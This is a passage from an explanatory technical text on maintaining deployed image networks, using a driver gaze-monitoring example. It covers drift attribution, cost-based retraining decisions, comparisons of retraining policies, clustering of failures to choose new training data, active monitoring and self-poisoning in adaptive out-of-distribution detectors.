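The second and third combinations never occurred, so the method estimates their error rates by reweighting the summer images. An image's weight is its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. To simulate winter sun, each low-sun image gets a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3, and every other image gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Of 1,000 summer images, 100 have low sun and include 20 errors, and the other 900 include 36. The weighted number of errors is 3 × 20 + 0.78 × 36, or about 88 per 1,000 images, which is the 8.8% in the table.

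Nobody can write down the probability of a whole image, so Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to tell old data from new. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an image a 75% chance of being new, that image's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. To separate the effect of the scratches from that of the light, they divide this weight by the weight that the light alone would give.

The last step averages each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes could have happened. Low sun adds 3.2 points if it comes first and 7.2 if it comes second, so its share is 5.2. The scratches add 2.0 points if they come first and 6.0 if they come second, so their share is 4.0. The two shares add up to the full rise of 9.2 points.

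These shares are easy to misuse when choosing a remedy. The scratches have a share of 4.0 points, but replacing the lens covers in winter would lower the error rate by 6 points, from 14.8% to 8.8%, because scratches cause errors when the sun is low. To work out what a remedy would achieve, an engineer needs the combinations in the table as well as the shares.

The method needs labelled data from both periods and a correct causal graph that includes every relevant variable. Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that the same loss of performance is attributed entirely to one of two variables, depending on which causes the other. The old data must also contain some examples of everything in the new data. If no summer image came from a scratched cover, no weighting can show how scratches affect performance. The method therefore works best when the mix of familiar images has changed,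 and it is weakest on new kinds of input, which many monitors are meant to catch.

### When retraining is worth its cost

Suppose the engineer now has an estimate, *p*, of the probability that a real shift has made the network worse. Let *R* be the cost of retraining and *S* the loss from keeping a stale network if the shift is real. Retraining costs *R* whatever the cause turns out to be. Leaving the network alone costs *S* if the shift is real and nothing if it is not, or *pS* on average. Retraining is cheaper when *R* < *pS*, which means

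*p* > *R* / *S*

Katz states this rule and argues that engineers should derive their thresholds from costs instead of picking values that seem reasonable. If retraining costs 2,000 and keeping a stale model costs 10,000, the engineer should retrain when the probability of a real shift exceeds 0.2. An ordinary drift test measures only how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, so it would raise the same alarm whether retraining cost 200 or 200,000.

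The rule assumes that retraining removes the whole loss. If it removes only a fraction *f*, the threshold becomes *R*/(*fS*), so a retraining that removes half of the loss needs a probability above 0.4. Retraining can fall short in this way when the engineer does it too soon, with too little new data. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test, CALIPER, for whether there is enough. After a drift alarm, CALIPER predicts each new reading from similar recent ones. It recommends retraining once there are enough similar readings and the predictions no longer get worse when the closest ones are given more weight. Across four datasets, retraining when CALIPER recommended it matched or beat retraining with the best fixed amount of data. CALIPER assumes that each reading follows from the one before it, so it suits sensor signals better than a collection of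 images from many drivers.

The costs are often rough guesses. Katz gives the example of a forecasting team for which retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day, so retraining saves money if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. He recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. For a gaze network, the harm from staying stale includes missed warnings to inattentive drivers, and people will disagree about how large that harm is. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but it shows how much the decision depends on it.

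### What an explanation adds to the decision

An explanation can change the decision by changing *p*. All the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose that an alarm of this kind means a real shift 30% of the time and a sensor fault the other 70%. Since 0.3 exceeds the threshold of 0.2, an engineer who sees only the alarm should retrain. Now suppose the explanation attributes the alarm to one colour channel of the camera. That pattern appears in 10% of real shifts and 80% of sensor faults. Out of 1,000 such alarms:

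- 300 come from real shifts, and 30 of these show the pattern.
- 700 come from sensor faults, and 560 of these show the pattern.

Of the 590 alarms with the pattern, 30 come from real shifts, or about 0.05. This is well below 0.2, so the engineer should leave the network alone and fix the camera. If the alarms continue afterwards, she has reason to reconsider.

The explanation also saves money. Without it, she would retrain after all 1,000 alarms, at an average cost of 2,000 per alarm. With it, she would retrain only after the 410 alarms that lack the pattern, which costs 820,000, and would miss 30 real shifts, which costs 300,000. The average falls to 1,120 per alarm. These figures leave out the cost of fixing the camera, which she would pay either way.

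With these costs, the explanation can change the decision only if the pattern is at least 1.7 times as common in sensor faults as in real shifts. If a method attributed 80% of alarms to the camera channel whatever the cause, the probability would stay at 30% and the explanation would not help with the decision. Even an accurate explanation of the monitor's score might not distinguish a fault from a real shift, because a change in lighting might also affect one channel most. The carmaker would have to measure how often each pattern occurs, either from past alarms with known causes or by adding simulated camera faults to recorded images.

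The threshold also depends on how much a stale network costs. If it cost 100,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.02, and even a 5% chance of a real shift would justify retraining. The engineer should then fix the camera before retraining, so that she doesn't train the new network on faulty images.

### How retraining policies compare

Three recent studies compared policies for deciding when to retrain. The policies relied on error rates, drift statistics, forecasts of accuracy or checks of data quality, and none used explanations. The experiments therefore do not directly support the saving in the invented example, but they do show where policies without explanations go wrong.

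*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how accurate the current model and future retrained ones will be. Its policy fits a simple regression to the records of a few earlier models, using each model's age and summary statistics of the shift. The policy then compares cautious estimates of the total cost of retraining and of waiting. It was tested on seven datasets against drift detectors and an earlier cost-aware method, over a range of retraining costs. It had the lowest overall cost on six datasets, though the margin was tiny on some of them.

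On electricity price data, one of the drift detectors retrained once on average whether the cost of retraining was low or high, because it could not take that cost into account. The forecasting policy retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. With the high retraining cost, the policy's total cost was 2.69, compared with 3.27 for the detector and 2.68 for a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future.

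Regol and colleagues also proved a limit on retraining that an engineer can use before building anything. The best schedule over *T* periods retrains at most *T* − √(α/*L*) times, where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong, and *L* is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. Over 12 months, with α = 0.5 and *L* = 0.004, the limit is 12 − √125, or about 0.8. This is less than one, so the best schedule never retrains.

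Dasari's August 2026 study limited each retraining policy to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, with a delay before each new model took effect. It covered 3,933 runs on simulated data, network traffic and loans, all with a simple linear classifier. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule and another when the recent error rate passed a threshold. A third used ADWIN, a drift detector that compares older and newer errors. The table gives the average accuracy after the drift on the simulated data, for models that did not change between retrainings.

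| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift detector (ADWIN) | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best under sudden and gradual drift, even though it ignored the data. It trailed under recurring drift, but the difference was not statistically significant. The error threshold failed because it reacted to noise. With short delays, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the drift and never after it. Longer delays raised its accuracy under sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7% because they kept it from using up its budget so early. The drift detector, by contrast, often missed gradual drift.

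An explanation that separated noise from a real shift might prevent the first of these failures, but it could not help with a drift that raised no alarm. Dasari also found that the choice of policy hardly mattered when the model learned from every new example as it arrived, with no practically important difference in any of the 54 comparisons. That setting assumes that the correct answer is available immediately, but someone usually has to label a gaze image first.

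*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether knowing the cause helps. Its policy retrains only if a detector has reported drift, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person. A retrained model first handles 20% of the data and then all of it, and the policy restores the old model if the new one does worse. The policy also checks for signs of corrupted data, such as a feature stuck at one value, and does not retrain while they last.

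A test on 13 data streams, eight real and five with planted changes, compared the cautious policy with six others. When one retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, the best policies on every stream were simpler ones that retrained frequently. The cautious policy beat retraining on every drift alarm, retraining on a schedule and never retraining, all three at once, on only four streams, and only when one retraining counted as many wrong predictions. On one of those streams, it had to count as between 41 and 1,013. The cautious policy did avoid unnecessary retraining. On a stream with one sudden planted drift, it retrained twice per run before the drift, while the policy that retrained on every alarm did so 17 times.

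The results on corrupted data are a problem for the argument that engineers should find the cause of an alarm before acting on it. On a stream of flight delays with obvious corruption, the quality check caught 99.9% of the corrupted records. Yet the policy that used this check made about 23,000 fewer correct predictions, out of 539,383, than the one that retrained on every alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this to their policy training each new model on fewer labelled examples, and to the type of model they used, which coped badly with this dataset. The result therefore shows that a correct diagnosis can help less than some extra training data, not that diagnosing corruption is useless.

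In a follow-up, they placed a real drift shortly after a period of corruption. One version of the policy resumed retraining once the data had been clean for 200 records, and the other waited for a fixed 5,000 records. The version that checked the data was ready when the drift came in all 30 runs and reached 67.0% accuracy. The other was still waiting in all 30 and reached 62.5%. Knowing that the fault had ended clearly helped here. But the researchers built this stream to produce that effect, and if the drift had come 200 records earlier, both versions would have missed its start.

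## Grouping failures by cause and choosing data for retraining

Once the engineer decides to retrain the gaze network, she has to choose new training images. The test cars record far more images than anyone could label, and most show situations the network already handles. If she knew what the failures had in common, she could look for more images with the same features.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, present a method for this called HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks). They developed it with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors, and one of their test cases is a network that sorts images of eyes into eight gaze directions. HUDD has seven steps:

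1. HUDD computes heatmaps for every test image that the network got wrong and groups the images with similar heatmaps.
2. Engineers look at a few images from each group and work out what they have in common.
3. Engineers collect or generate a large pool of new images without labels.
4. HUDD selects the images in the pool that most resemble the failures in each group.
5. Engineers label only the selected images.
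6. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size.
7. HUDD retrains the network on the old and new images together, starting from its current weights.

### From heatmaps to groups of failures

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Kauffmann and colleagues used to trace a monitor's score back to the pixels. HUDD instead traces back the score of the class that the network wrongly chose. The propagation divides each neuron's relevance, meaning its share of that score, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to each one's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 4 has two inputs. One has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, for a product of 6, and the other has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, for a product of 2. The first input then receives 3 units of relevance and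 the second receives 1.

An engineer explaining a single alarm would look at a heatmap of pixels. HUDD instead uses heatmaps of the neurons inside the network, because inner layers tend to ignore details such as the background. One of these heatmaps can have 169 × 256 = 43,264 values, too many for a person to read, but a program can still measure the distance between two of them. HUDD rescales the values to between 0 and 1, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With only two neurons, the heatmaps (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6) differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.5.

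Hierarchical clustering then groups the failures. Each failure starts as its own cluster, and at each step the program merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. If four failures had the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 on a single neuron, the program would first merge 0.1 with 0.2, then 0.7 with 0.9, and finally the two pairs. The last merge would combine very different images, so the program should stop before making it. HUDD looks for the number of clusters beyond which splitting barely makes them tighter. It repeats this for every layer of the network and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

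### Different causes need different remedies

The clusters from IEE's gaze network show why an engineer should look at them before ordering more data.

| What the images share | Why the network fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gaze angle is close to the border between two directions | The training set has too few such images | Label more of them and retrain |
| The eye looks at the middle centre | The network has no class for this direction | Add a class |
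| The eye is closed | The network has no class for closed eyes | Add a class |
| The face is in an unlikely position and the pupil barely shows | The simulator that drew the images produced unrealistic ones | Improve the simulator |

Failures with the same wrong answer can have different causes. Two of the clusters contain images that the network classified as "top centre", which covers angles from 67.5 to 112.5 degrees. In one cluster, the true angle was just over the border with "top right", and more examples near the border should help. In the other, the eye was looking straight ahead, which is not one of the network's eight options, so extra images can't teach it to give that answer. Counting errors only by class would have mixed the two problems together.

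The automatic steps don't use anything the engineers learn from inspecting the clusters. If nobody inspected them, HUDD would still select images of eyes looking straight ahead, and someone would have to label each image with one of eight directions, all of them wrong.

### Which images to label

HUDD calculates how many new images to select for each cluster with the formula

*U* = (*T* × *s*) × (1 − *A*) × (*c* / *C*)

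where *T* is the number of test images, *A* is the network's accuracy on them, *c* is the number of failures in the cluster and *C* is the total number of failures. The selection factor *s* sets the labelling budget, and Fahmy and colleagues used 0.3. Suppose there are 10,000 test images, the accuracy is 90%, and a cluster holds 200 of the 1,000 failures. The formula gives 3,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 60 images to label.

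The number of test images times the error rate is the number of failures, so the formula reduces to the selection factor times the size of the cluster, here 0.3 × 200. The engineer would label 300 images across all the clusters.

To fill these quotas, HUDD matches each image in the pool to the cluster that contains the most similar failure. Each cluster is filled with the closest images first, and once it is full, the others go to their next-closest cluster. Without quotas, HUDD would also select harmless images, because every image is closest to some cluster. The method for setting the quotas assumes that the pool has the same error rate as the test set and the same causes of error. If the pool held only ten images like those in the cluster of 200, its other 50 places would go to images that the network may already classify correctly.

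The balancing step gives rare causes the same weight as common ones. A cluster of 20 failures would have a quota of six images, which HUDD would duplicate until there were 60. The network would then see each image about ten times as often, so it might memorize those six images instead of learning to handle the cause.

### Results on six networks

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four used simulated images to detect gaze direction, closed eyes, head pose and facial landmarks (points such as the corners of the mouth). The other two used real photographs to recognize traffic signs and to detect whether a person wears glasses.

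The researchers used the simulator's settings to check whether the images in a cluster had anything in common. For each property, such as gaze angle or lighting, they compared the variance within a cluster with the variance among all failures. For example, if the variance of the gaze angle is 8,000 among all failures and 400 within a cluster, it is 95% lower in the cluster. At least one property's variance was lower by half or more in every gaze and head-pose cluster, in 96% of the landmark clusters and in 57% of the closed-eye clusters.

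They also checked whether the shared property was a plausible cause of errors, using a list of risky conditions such as a gaze angle near a border. About 87% of the gaze clusters, 88% of the head-pose clusters and 57% of the closed-eye clusters passed. The check was lenient for gaze angles. The borders are 45 degrees apart, and a cluster counted as close to one if its average angle was within 11.25 degrees of it. Half of all possible angles meet that condition, so a cluster whose images had similar angles for an unrelated reason would pass about half the time.

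Failures in a cluster may share a property that didn't cause them. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes a more direct test for a common cause, which retrains the network with 85% of one cluster's failures added to the training data. If those failures have the same cause, accuracy should improve more on the cluster's remaining images than on other clusters.

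The clusters greatly reduce the number of images to inspect. HUDD grouped the gaze network's failures into 16 clusters, so an engineer who looks at five images from each would inspect 80 of the 5,371 failures, or 1.5%. The share to inspect was highest for facial landmarks, at 23%, because HUDD clustered the failures separately for seven parts of the face.

For retraining, Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two methods that required people to label the same number of images. One added randomly chosen images from the pool. The other also started with randomly chosen images but kept only those that the network got wrong. The table shows accuracy on the test set, averaged over ten runs, and its third column gives the result for the better of these two methods.

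| Network | Before | Random labelling | HUDD | HUDD's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 0.43 |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 1.40 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 0.30 |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 0.37 |

### How much the selection adds

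HUDD's largest gain was 30.24 percentage points, for facial landmarks, but labelling randomly chosen images gained 28.84 points on the same network. HUDD's selection therefore accounts for only 1.40 points, about 5% of the gain. That share was also small for head pose, traffic signs and glasses, and about a third for closed eyes. The gaze network was the only one that improved with HUDD's selection but not with random images, which made it slightly worse.

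Random images probably helped so much with landmarks and head pose because the pool contained new faces. The researchers had trained both networks on six simulated faces and tested them on a seventh. The pool added two more, so almost any image from it would have added something new to the training data. A carmaker whose training set already includes thousands of drivers should expect a much smaller gain.

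HUDD's small lead over the random methods may be overstated. Fahmy and colleagues clustered the errors on the test set, selected new images that resembled those errors, and measured accuracy on the same test set. The random methods selected images without using those errors. A fairer comparison would use one set of labelled images to find the clusters and another to measure accuracy.

The experiment also can't show whether HUDD's lead came from choosing similar images or from balancing the clusters, because the random methods did neither. Keeping only the hard examples was not enough, since on five of the six networks random labelling did slightly better when the researchers kept all the images than when they kept only the errors. But this is a weak test of hard examples, because discarding the images the network got right left far fewer different images to learn from. A better test would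 spend the same labelling budget on the images the network was least confident about. If those worked as well as HUDD's images, the engineer would not need heatmaps to choose her data.

### SAFE groups failures without looking inside the network

A carmaker that buys its gaze network from a supplier may not be able to compute heatmaps. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SAFE for such cases. It needs only the images and a record of which ones the network got wrong.

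SAFE passes the failing images through VGG-16, a public network trained on everyday photographs, and reduces the output to 256 features per image. It then groups the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. An image with enough neighbours within a set distance becomes a core point, and core points that lie close together form a cluster. Images far from any core point count as noise. The clusters can have any shape, so a long series of images in which a head gradually turns away could form a single cluster. To choose new images for labelling, SAFE takes those closest to the core points.

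The table compares HUDD with SAFE on three measures. The first is the share of clusters in which the variance of at least one property fell by 90% or more. The second is the share of the listed risky conditions that at least one cluster captured. SAFE's figures for these two measures are medians over ten runs, except for the landmark network, where they come from a single run.

| Network | Very similar clusters, HUDD / SAFE | Risky conditions captured, HUDD / SAFE | Accuracy after retraining, HUDD / SAFE |
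|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 93% / 100% | 71% / 92% | 96.23% / 96.74% |
| Closed eyes | 29% / 100% | 50% / 64% | 94.41% / 96.29% |
| Head pose | 82% / 90% | 60% / 80% | 68.13% / 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 85% / 90% | not measured | 75.23% / 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | not measured | not measured | 93.03% / 93.47% |
| Glasses | not measured | not measured | 97.04% / 97.14% |

SAFE did better than HUDD on every measure, although its lead in accuracy on the glasses network was not statistically significant. For landmarks, part of its lead may come from labelling 659 images instead of HUDD's 502. SAFE also needed much less time and memory. On the gaze network, computing its features took 3 minutes and 74 megabytes of memory, compared with 65 minutes and about 79 gigabytes for HUDD's heatmaps.

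The middle column also weakens Fahmy and colleagues' conclusion that HUDD had found all the distinct causes of error, because here it captured only 50% to 71% of the risky conditions. But some of those conditions may not have caused errors. For example, the list for the closed-eye network includes eight gaze angles, which have little to do with whether an eye is closed.

Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people can identify what the images in a cluster have in common. They showed images to 19 doctoral students, who chose from a list of answers. With five images, 89% of answers were correct, compared with 84% for ten and 74% for fifteen. These differences were not statistically significant, but the results suggest that five images are enough. The students' task was easier than an engineer's, because an engineer has no list to choose from.

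### Whether the heatmaps help

SAFE's results suggest that grouping failures is useful but does not require explanations of the network. A later study by the same group, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), supports this. It compared 99 combinations of features and clustering methods. To know the true causes of the failures, the researchers took images that the networks had classified correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by adding blur, noise or darkness, or by drawing a mask or sunglasses on the face.

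They then measured the purity of each cluster, the share of its images that have the most common cause. If 18 of 20 images in a cluster have sunglasses, its purity is 90%. The median purity was 80% for methods that used features from a public network without further training, and 65% for methods that used heatmaps or autoencoders. The best method averaged 94.9%.

The researchers suggest that heatmaps did worse because they show which parts of an image influenced the answer, while blur and darkness affect the whole image. One blurred face might have a shadow on the mouth and another a shadow on the eyes. Their heatmaps would differ, so the method would put them in different clusters even though blur caused both failures.

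This comparison may favour general image features because most of the planted causes were obvious visual changes. Heatmaps might do better when two images look alike but the network fails on them for different reasons. But for glare, tinted glasses and fogged lenses, the engineer can reasonably start with SAFE's simpler approach.

Rare causes were harder to find. With one of the best methods, clusters for common causes averaged 100% purity, compared with 94% for rarer causes. Every common cause had a cluster that was at least 90% pure, but only 85% of the rarer causes did.

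### Failure groups described in words

HUDD and SAFE produce groups of images that someone has to interpret. Newer methods use language models to describe each group, so an engineer can search for "tinted glasses in low sun" or ask test drivers to record it.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes the images before grouping them. A vision-language model proposes attributes that might cause errors, such as lighting or whether something covers the object, and tags every image. HiBug2 then looks for combinations of tags on which the network does badly. There are far too many combinations to check them all, so HiBug2 drops any group with fewer than ten images. It can then skip every narrower version of that group, because adding a tag never makes a group larger. For example, if only eight images have both "tinted glasses" and "low sun", HiBug2 doesn't need to check any combination that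 adds a third tag to those two.

This search can produce more groups than anyone could inspect. For a network that recognizes five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 groups on which accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below average. Some of these are probably chance results. If a network classifies 78% of images correctly, about one in 20 random groups of ten images would score that badly. The engineer should therefore give more weight to large groups.

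The retraining test was fairer than HUDD's, because Chen and colleagues measured the results on images they had not used to find the groups. Each method added the same number of new images. The scores are accuracy for classification and average precision for the other two tasks.

| Task | Before | Random images | HiBug (earlier version) | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% |
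| Locating body joints | 82.2% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 65.1% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.3% |

HiBug2 beat random selection by 1.0 to 2.8 points, between a third and nearly nine tenths of its total gain. It also beat its earlier version by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Both versions chose new images by the same rule, so the improvement over the earlier version probably came from better descriptions of the failures. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that the quality of an explanation affects retraining, although the effect is small. Chen and colleagues did not compare HiBug2 with choosing the images on which the network was least confident.

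The benefit was larger in an experiment with a robot. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method in which one language model explains each failure from video and another sorts the explanations into named groups. For a robot that moves around offices, the groups included thin objects and featureless walls. The researchers collected 40,000 more training samples in places with these features, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. When they collected the same number of samples evenly across the building, it fell only to 34%, so targeting accounts for 16 of the 28 percentage points. This was a single proof-of-concept experiment, and the improvement was in the kinds of place where the robot had often failed.

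The individual explanations were often wrong. In a test on kitchen robots, they matched the experts' explanations in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones. The groups can still be useful if the mistakes are scattered, because one wrong explanation hardly changes a group of a hundred. But if the model regularly mistook glare for tinted glasses, the engineer would collect the wrong images.

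*GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to suggest failure patterns and then checks them against particular regions of the images, which helps when a network misses only one of several objects. *LADDER* (2024) looks for attributes that a network wrongly depends on. For example, a network might miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube because it has learned to look for the tube. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER can correct such errors by retraining the network on a balanced set of images, and this worked better than changing the weights of existing images.

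### Starting from alarms instead of known errors

HUDD and SAFE start with test images that the network is known to have misread, but many alarms from cars in service are false. In the earlier example, only 950 of 5,900 alarms a day were true. If the engineer clustered the images from all the alarms, many clusters would show what causes false alarms, and retraining the network on those clusters would be mostly wasted effort.

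She therefore needs people to label a sample of the alarms. The smallest set of failures in HUDD's experiments had 506 images. If 16% of alarms are true, she would have to label about 3,100 alarms to find that many real errors. This work is in addition to labelling the new training images, and the studies of HUDD and SAFE do not include it. *CAFD* (2026) describes a method that might reduce this work. It records how often each concept appears in images that a network classified correctly and in those it misclassified, and uses this to predict which unlabelled images the network will get wrong. The engineer could label the alarms with the highest predicted risk first, as long as she also labelled some at random to check the predictions.

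If most of the false alarms she finds show drivers with clear glasses, she can adjust the monitor without changing the network. She could also group alarms by the explanation of the monitor's score, such as which dimensions were too high, instead of the explanation of the network's answer. HUDD and SAFE have not been tested this way, so she would have to check whether such groups share a cause.

Errors that raise no alarm are much harder to collect. In the example, the monitor misses 50 errors among 94,100 silent images a day, so the engineer would have to label about 1,900 silent images, on average, to find one error. If she used only alarms, she would add training data for the errors the monitor already catches and none for the kinds it always misses. Engineers therefore still need ordinary test sets with known answers.

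Failure groups can also improve the monitor. Gupta and colleagues gave a list of the failure groups they had found to a language model that monitors driving videos. The model's F1 score rose from 54% to 71% on familiar kinds of video and from 70% to 78% on videos from a different collection. Its warnings also came about 0.14 seconds earlier on average.

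## Adapting a network in service and repairing its weights

Choosing images, labelling them and retraining the gaze network can take weeks, and the cars keep misreading the same drivers in the meantime. It is faster to let the system learn from its alarms while the cars are on the road, or to change some of the network's weights to correct a known fault. Either can break something that used to work, so the engineer has to test the result as carefully as she would a new network.

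### Learning from labelled alarms

Lukina and colleagues designed their distance score for a system that learns while it runs, an approach they call active monitoring. The system consists of a copy of the network, the monitor and a person who supplies correct labels. It handles each image as follows:

1. The network chooses a class, and the monitor measures how far the image's features lie from the training images of that class.
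2. If the distance is within the threshold for that class, the system outputs the class and moves on.
3. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and sends the person the image, the network's answer and the distance.
4. The person supplies the correct label, and the system adds the labelled image to its data.
5. The system updates its performance figures and decides whether to change the monitor or the network.

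| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images of a class the network doesn't know | 5% of the average class size | Add the class and rebuild the monitor |
| Share of the network's answers that are correct | Below 95% of its original value | Retrain the network and rebuild the monitor |
| Share of alarms that are true | Below 0.9 | Adjust the monitor |

The ten classes average 6,000 of the 60,000 training images each, so the system adds a new class after 300 examples. It replaces the network's last layers with new ones that have room for the extra class, then trains on the enlarged data.

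Adjusting the monitor takes less work. The system moves the cluster centres to fit the new data and raises the threshold for the class that caused the false alarm. If the old threshold is *t* and the image's distance is *d*, the new threshold is

*t* + (*d* − *t*) × *m* / *n*

where *m* is the number of examples needed to add a class and *n* is the number of images of this class that the system already has. Suppose the driver in tinted glasses really was looking at the road, so the alarm was false. His distance was 2 and the threshold was 1. With 6,000 images of "road", the threshold rises only to 1 + 1 × 300/6,000, or 1.05. If "road" were a new class with 300 images, the threshold would rise to 2 and the same image would pass. One false alarm therefore has a large effect on a new class and little effect on an established one.

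The system measures the network's accuracy in service only on images that raised an alarm, because only those receive labels. Errors on familiar-looking images, such as the images of drivers reading the low central screen in the earlier example, would therefore never trigger retraining.

### What active monitoring achieved

Lukina and colleagues tested the system on five image datasets, with networks trained on about half of the classes. The person could label 5% of the data, or 10% for the dataset of letters and digits. The table compares the distance monitor with a box monitor and a confidence monitor, in that order. The final number of known classes comes from the best of five runs, and the share of true alarms is an average.

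| Images | Label budget | Classes at start / in total | Classes known at the end | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3,000 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 81% / 60% / 71% |
| Clothing | 3,000 | 5 / 10 | 9 / 9 / 10 | 74% / 54% / 70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,500 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 75% / 61% / 53% |
| Traffic signs | 1,960 | 22 / 43 | 37 / 38 / 34 | 67% / 70% / 75% |
| Letters and digits | 11,280 | 24 / 47 | 42 / 47 / 47 | 81% / 71% / 69% |

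The distance monitor had the highest share of true alarms on four of the five collections, though its average never reached the target of 0.9. It did less well at finding new classes. On letters and digits, a monitor that raised alarms at random also learned all 47 classes, although only 39% of its alarms were true. Lukina and colleagues explain that a monitor that raises fewer alarms collects fewer labels and may miss new classes. They still prefer fewer false alarms, which makes sense when labels are expensive.

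The adapted networks were less accurate than networks trained on all the classes from the start. They reached 97% against 99% on digits and 87% against 88% on traffic signs, but only 54% against 79% on the photographs. For the photographs, the researchers had lowered the trigger for a new class to 1% of the average class size, or 50 images. They advise using the adapted network to assist monitoring, not to replace the original network. In the car, the approved gaze network would therefore keep control of the chime while the copy learned.

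The experiments assume a labeller who is always available and always right. A car has no such labeller, since the driver is busy and an engineer might not see the image until a day later. Lukina and colleagues acknowledge that time-critical systems would have to postpone the labelling and the changes. Collecting enough examples would also take longer on the road. If 16% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example, a person would have to label about 1,900 alarms to find 300 novel images, and those might belong to several classes.

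### Forgetting and outdated monitors

A network that trains mostly on new images can get worse at classes it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the gaze network trained for a week on drivers in tinted glasses, it might misread drivers without glasses. Lukina and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping a sample of the old training data and mixing it with the new. Overall accuracy may barely change when the network gets worse at a rare class, so the engineer should check each class separately.

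Retraining also makes the monitor outdated, because it changes the values the monitor reads. In the earlier example, the cluster for "road" had its centre at 5 and a radius of 2 in the second dimension. Suppose that after retraining, ordinary "road" images have values around 8. The old monitor would measure a deviation of 1.5 radii for such an image and raise a false alarm. An image with a value of 5 would now be unusual, but the monitor would not raise an alarm.

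For this reason, the system rebuilds the monitor whenever it retrains the network. Rebuilding can take longer than retraining. On the photographs, retraining took about 4 minutes on a laptop processor and rebuilding the monitor took 41. A confidence monitor needs no cluster centres, but it can also stop fitting the network. In some experiments it raised more and more alarms as the network learned, probably because the network's confidence was lower on its new classes.

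### Detectors that learn from their own mistakes

Some detectors are designed to adapt without a labeller. They keep a bank of examples, add new inputs to it based on their own outputs, and score later inputs against it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how this can fail badly.

One such detector keeps a bank of inputs that it considers unfamiliar. When a batch contains only ordinary images, the detector still adds the strangest of them to the bank. Similar ordinary images then look more suspicious, so the detector adds more of them. Balachandran models this with the probability that the next addition is a mistake, which is roughly

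*a* + *bρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the bank that is already wrong. If *b* is below 1, the share settles at *a* / (1 − *b*). With *a* = 0.045 and *b* = 0.5, 9% of the bank ends up wrong. With the same *a* and *b* = 0.95, the figure is 90%. If *b* is 1 or more, the whole bank eventually consists of mistakes. Balachandran measured values of *b* around 0.95, so these detectors operate close to the point of collapse.

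The experiments covered 96 combinations of data and network. When novel inputs were at most 10% of the stream and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the bank was wrong. The detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of an identical detector that never adapted. With 1% novel inputs, all 96 combinations got worse. The gaze fleet in the earlier example also has 1% novel images, and they might well come in bursts, for instance on bright winter mornings.

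Balachandran's remedy compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of ordinary examples, so earlier mistakes can't influence later additions. With this remedy, at most 11% of the bank was wrong in the main experiments. However, the protected detector ranked inputs exactly as well as one that never adapted, so the remedy prevented harm but didn't improve detection.

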